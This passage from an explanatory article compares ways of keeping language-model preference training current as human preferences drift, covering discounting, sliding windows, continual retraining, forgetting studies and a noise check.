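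Meta compared eight of the versions with a baseline in seven-day randomised tests. Seven of them increased both the breadth and the depth of users' engagement, by up to 8.8% and 19.4% respectively. This is the strongest practical result among these approaches because it comes from real users, but it is weak evidence that fresher preferences caused the gains. In each round, the annotators judged replies from newer models, and Nie and colleagues also changed some of the questions they asked. The tests compared complete versions, so they can't separate the effects of these changes from any effect of drift. Engagement may also reflect users' desire to keep chatting more than their enjoyment of it.

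Training on new preferences can make a model forget old ones that people still hold. The survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) describes methods that fit the new preferences while penalising departures from earlier behaviour. One, CPPO, adapts the reinforcement learning step of RLHF. According to *Bring Your Own Knowledge* (2025), it weights each training sample to balance learning something new against keeping what the model already does well. Another, LifeAlign, stores a record of earlier preferences and uses it in later training.

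Methods that protect old behaviour do almost the opposite of discounting. They are designed to prevent forgetting, but if Ana no longer wants long recipes, the assistant should forget that she ever did. *Beyond Static Models* recognises this problem and argues that developers must also decide which values to preserve and which to update. A cooking assistant should probably keep its rule about undercooked chicken and drop its preference for two pages of background, but the developer can't tell which is which from the dates of the rankings.

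It is also unclear how much models forget. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) cites work in which adapting to new preferences erased some earlier ones, and a large study in which forgetting was often moderate and depended on the task and the test. It applies DPO to one set of preferences after another to test whether the model forgets some preference pairs more than others. If so, an average score could hide the loss of a few important preferences.

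Frequent retraining can lock in an early preference if people's tastes shift toward what the model shows them. However, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) prove in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* that mixing in enough data from a fixed outside source prevents this in the setting they analyze.

### Matching the method to the change

Each method suits a different reason for changed rankings.

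| Method | Main assumption | Best evidence so far | Change it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting by age | Newer comparisons are closer to present preferences | Up to 20 points more accurate than ordinary DPO under simulated drift | A lasting change that most labellers share, at an unknown date |
| Sliding window | Preferences are steady within the window | About as accurate as discounting in an artificial problem, with a suitable width | An abrupt, lasting change at a known date |
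| Separate rewards for moods | A few moods recur, and experience predicts the switches | Worked for simulated drivers, but found no clear moods in 10 people | Preferences that come and go |
| A few fresh choices | The person can supply them, ideally with response times | 70.5% accuracy on new people's food choices | A new user, or possibly a lasting change in one person |
| Continual retraining | New rankings keep arriving, and the developer knows which old ones still hold | Seven of eight new versions at Meta raised engagement | New kinds of answers, and drift after the first training |

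Other causes require better data instead of a new training method. Discounting old comparisons doesn't help if people rank recipes before tasting the results, because recent comparisons are just as wrong as old ones. If the wording of the question changed, the developer should keep the comparisons whose wording matches the intended use, whatever their age. If students replaced home cooks among the labellers but not among the users, discounting would push the reward model further towards the students' preferences.

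When answers change only because of noise, discounting older ones makes the estimate worse. A discount factor of 0.95 per period, applied over 100 periods, raises the standard error by about 60%. Before choosing a discount, a developer can check for noise by having labellers repeat some of the old comparisons.
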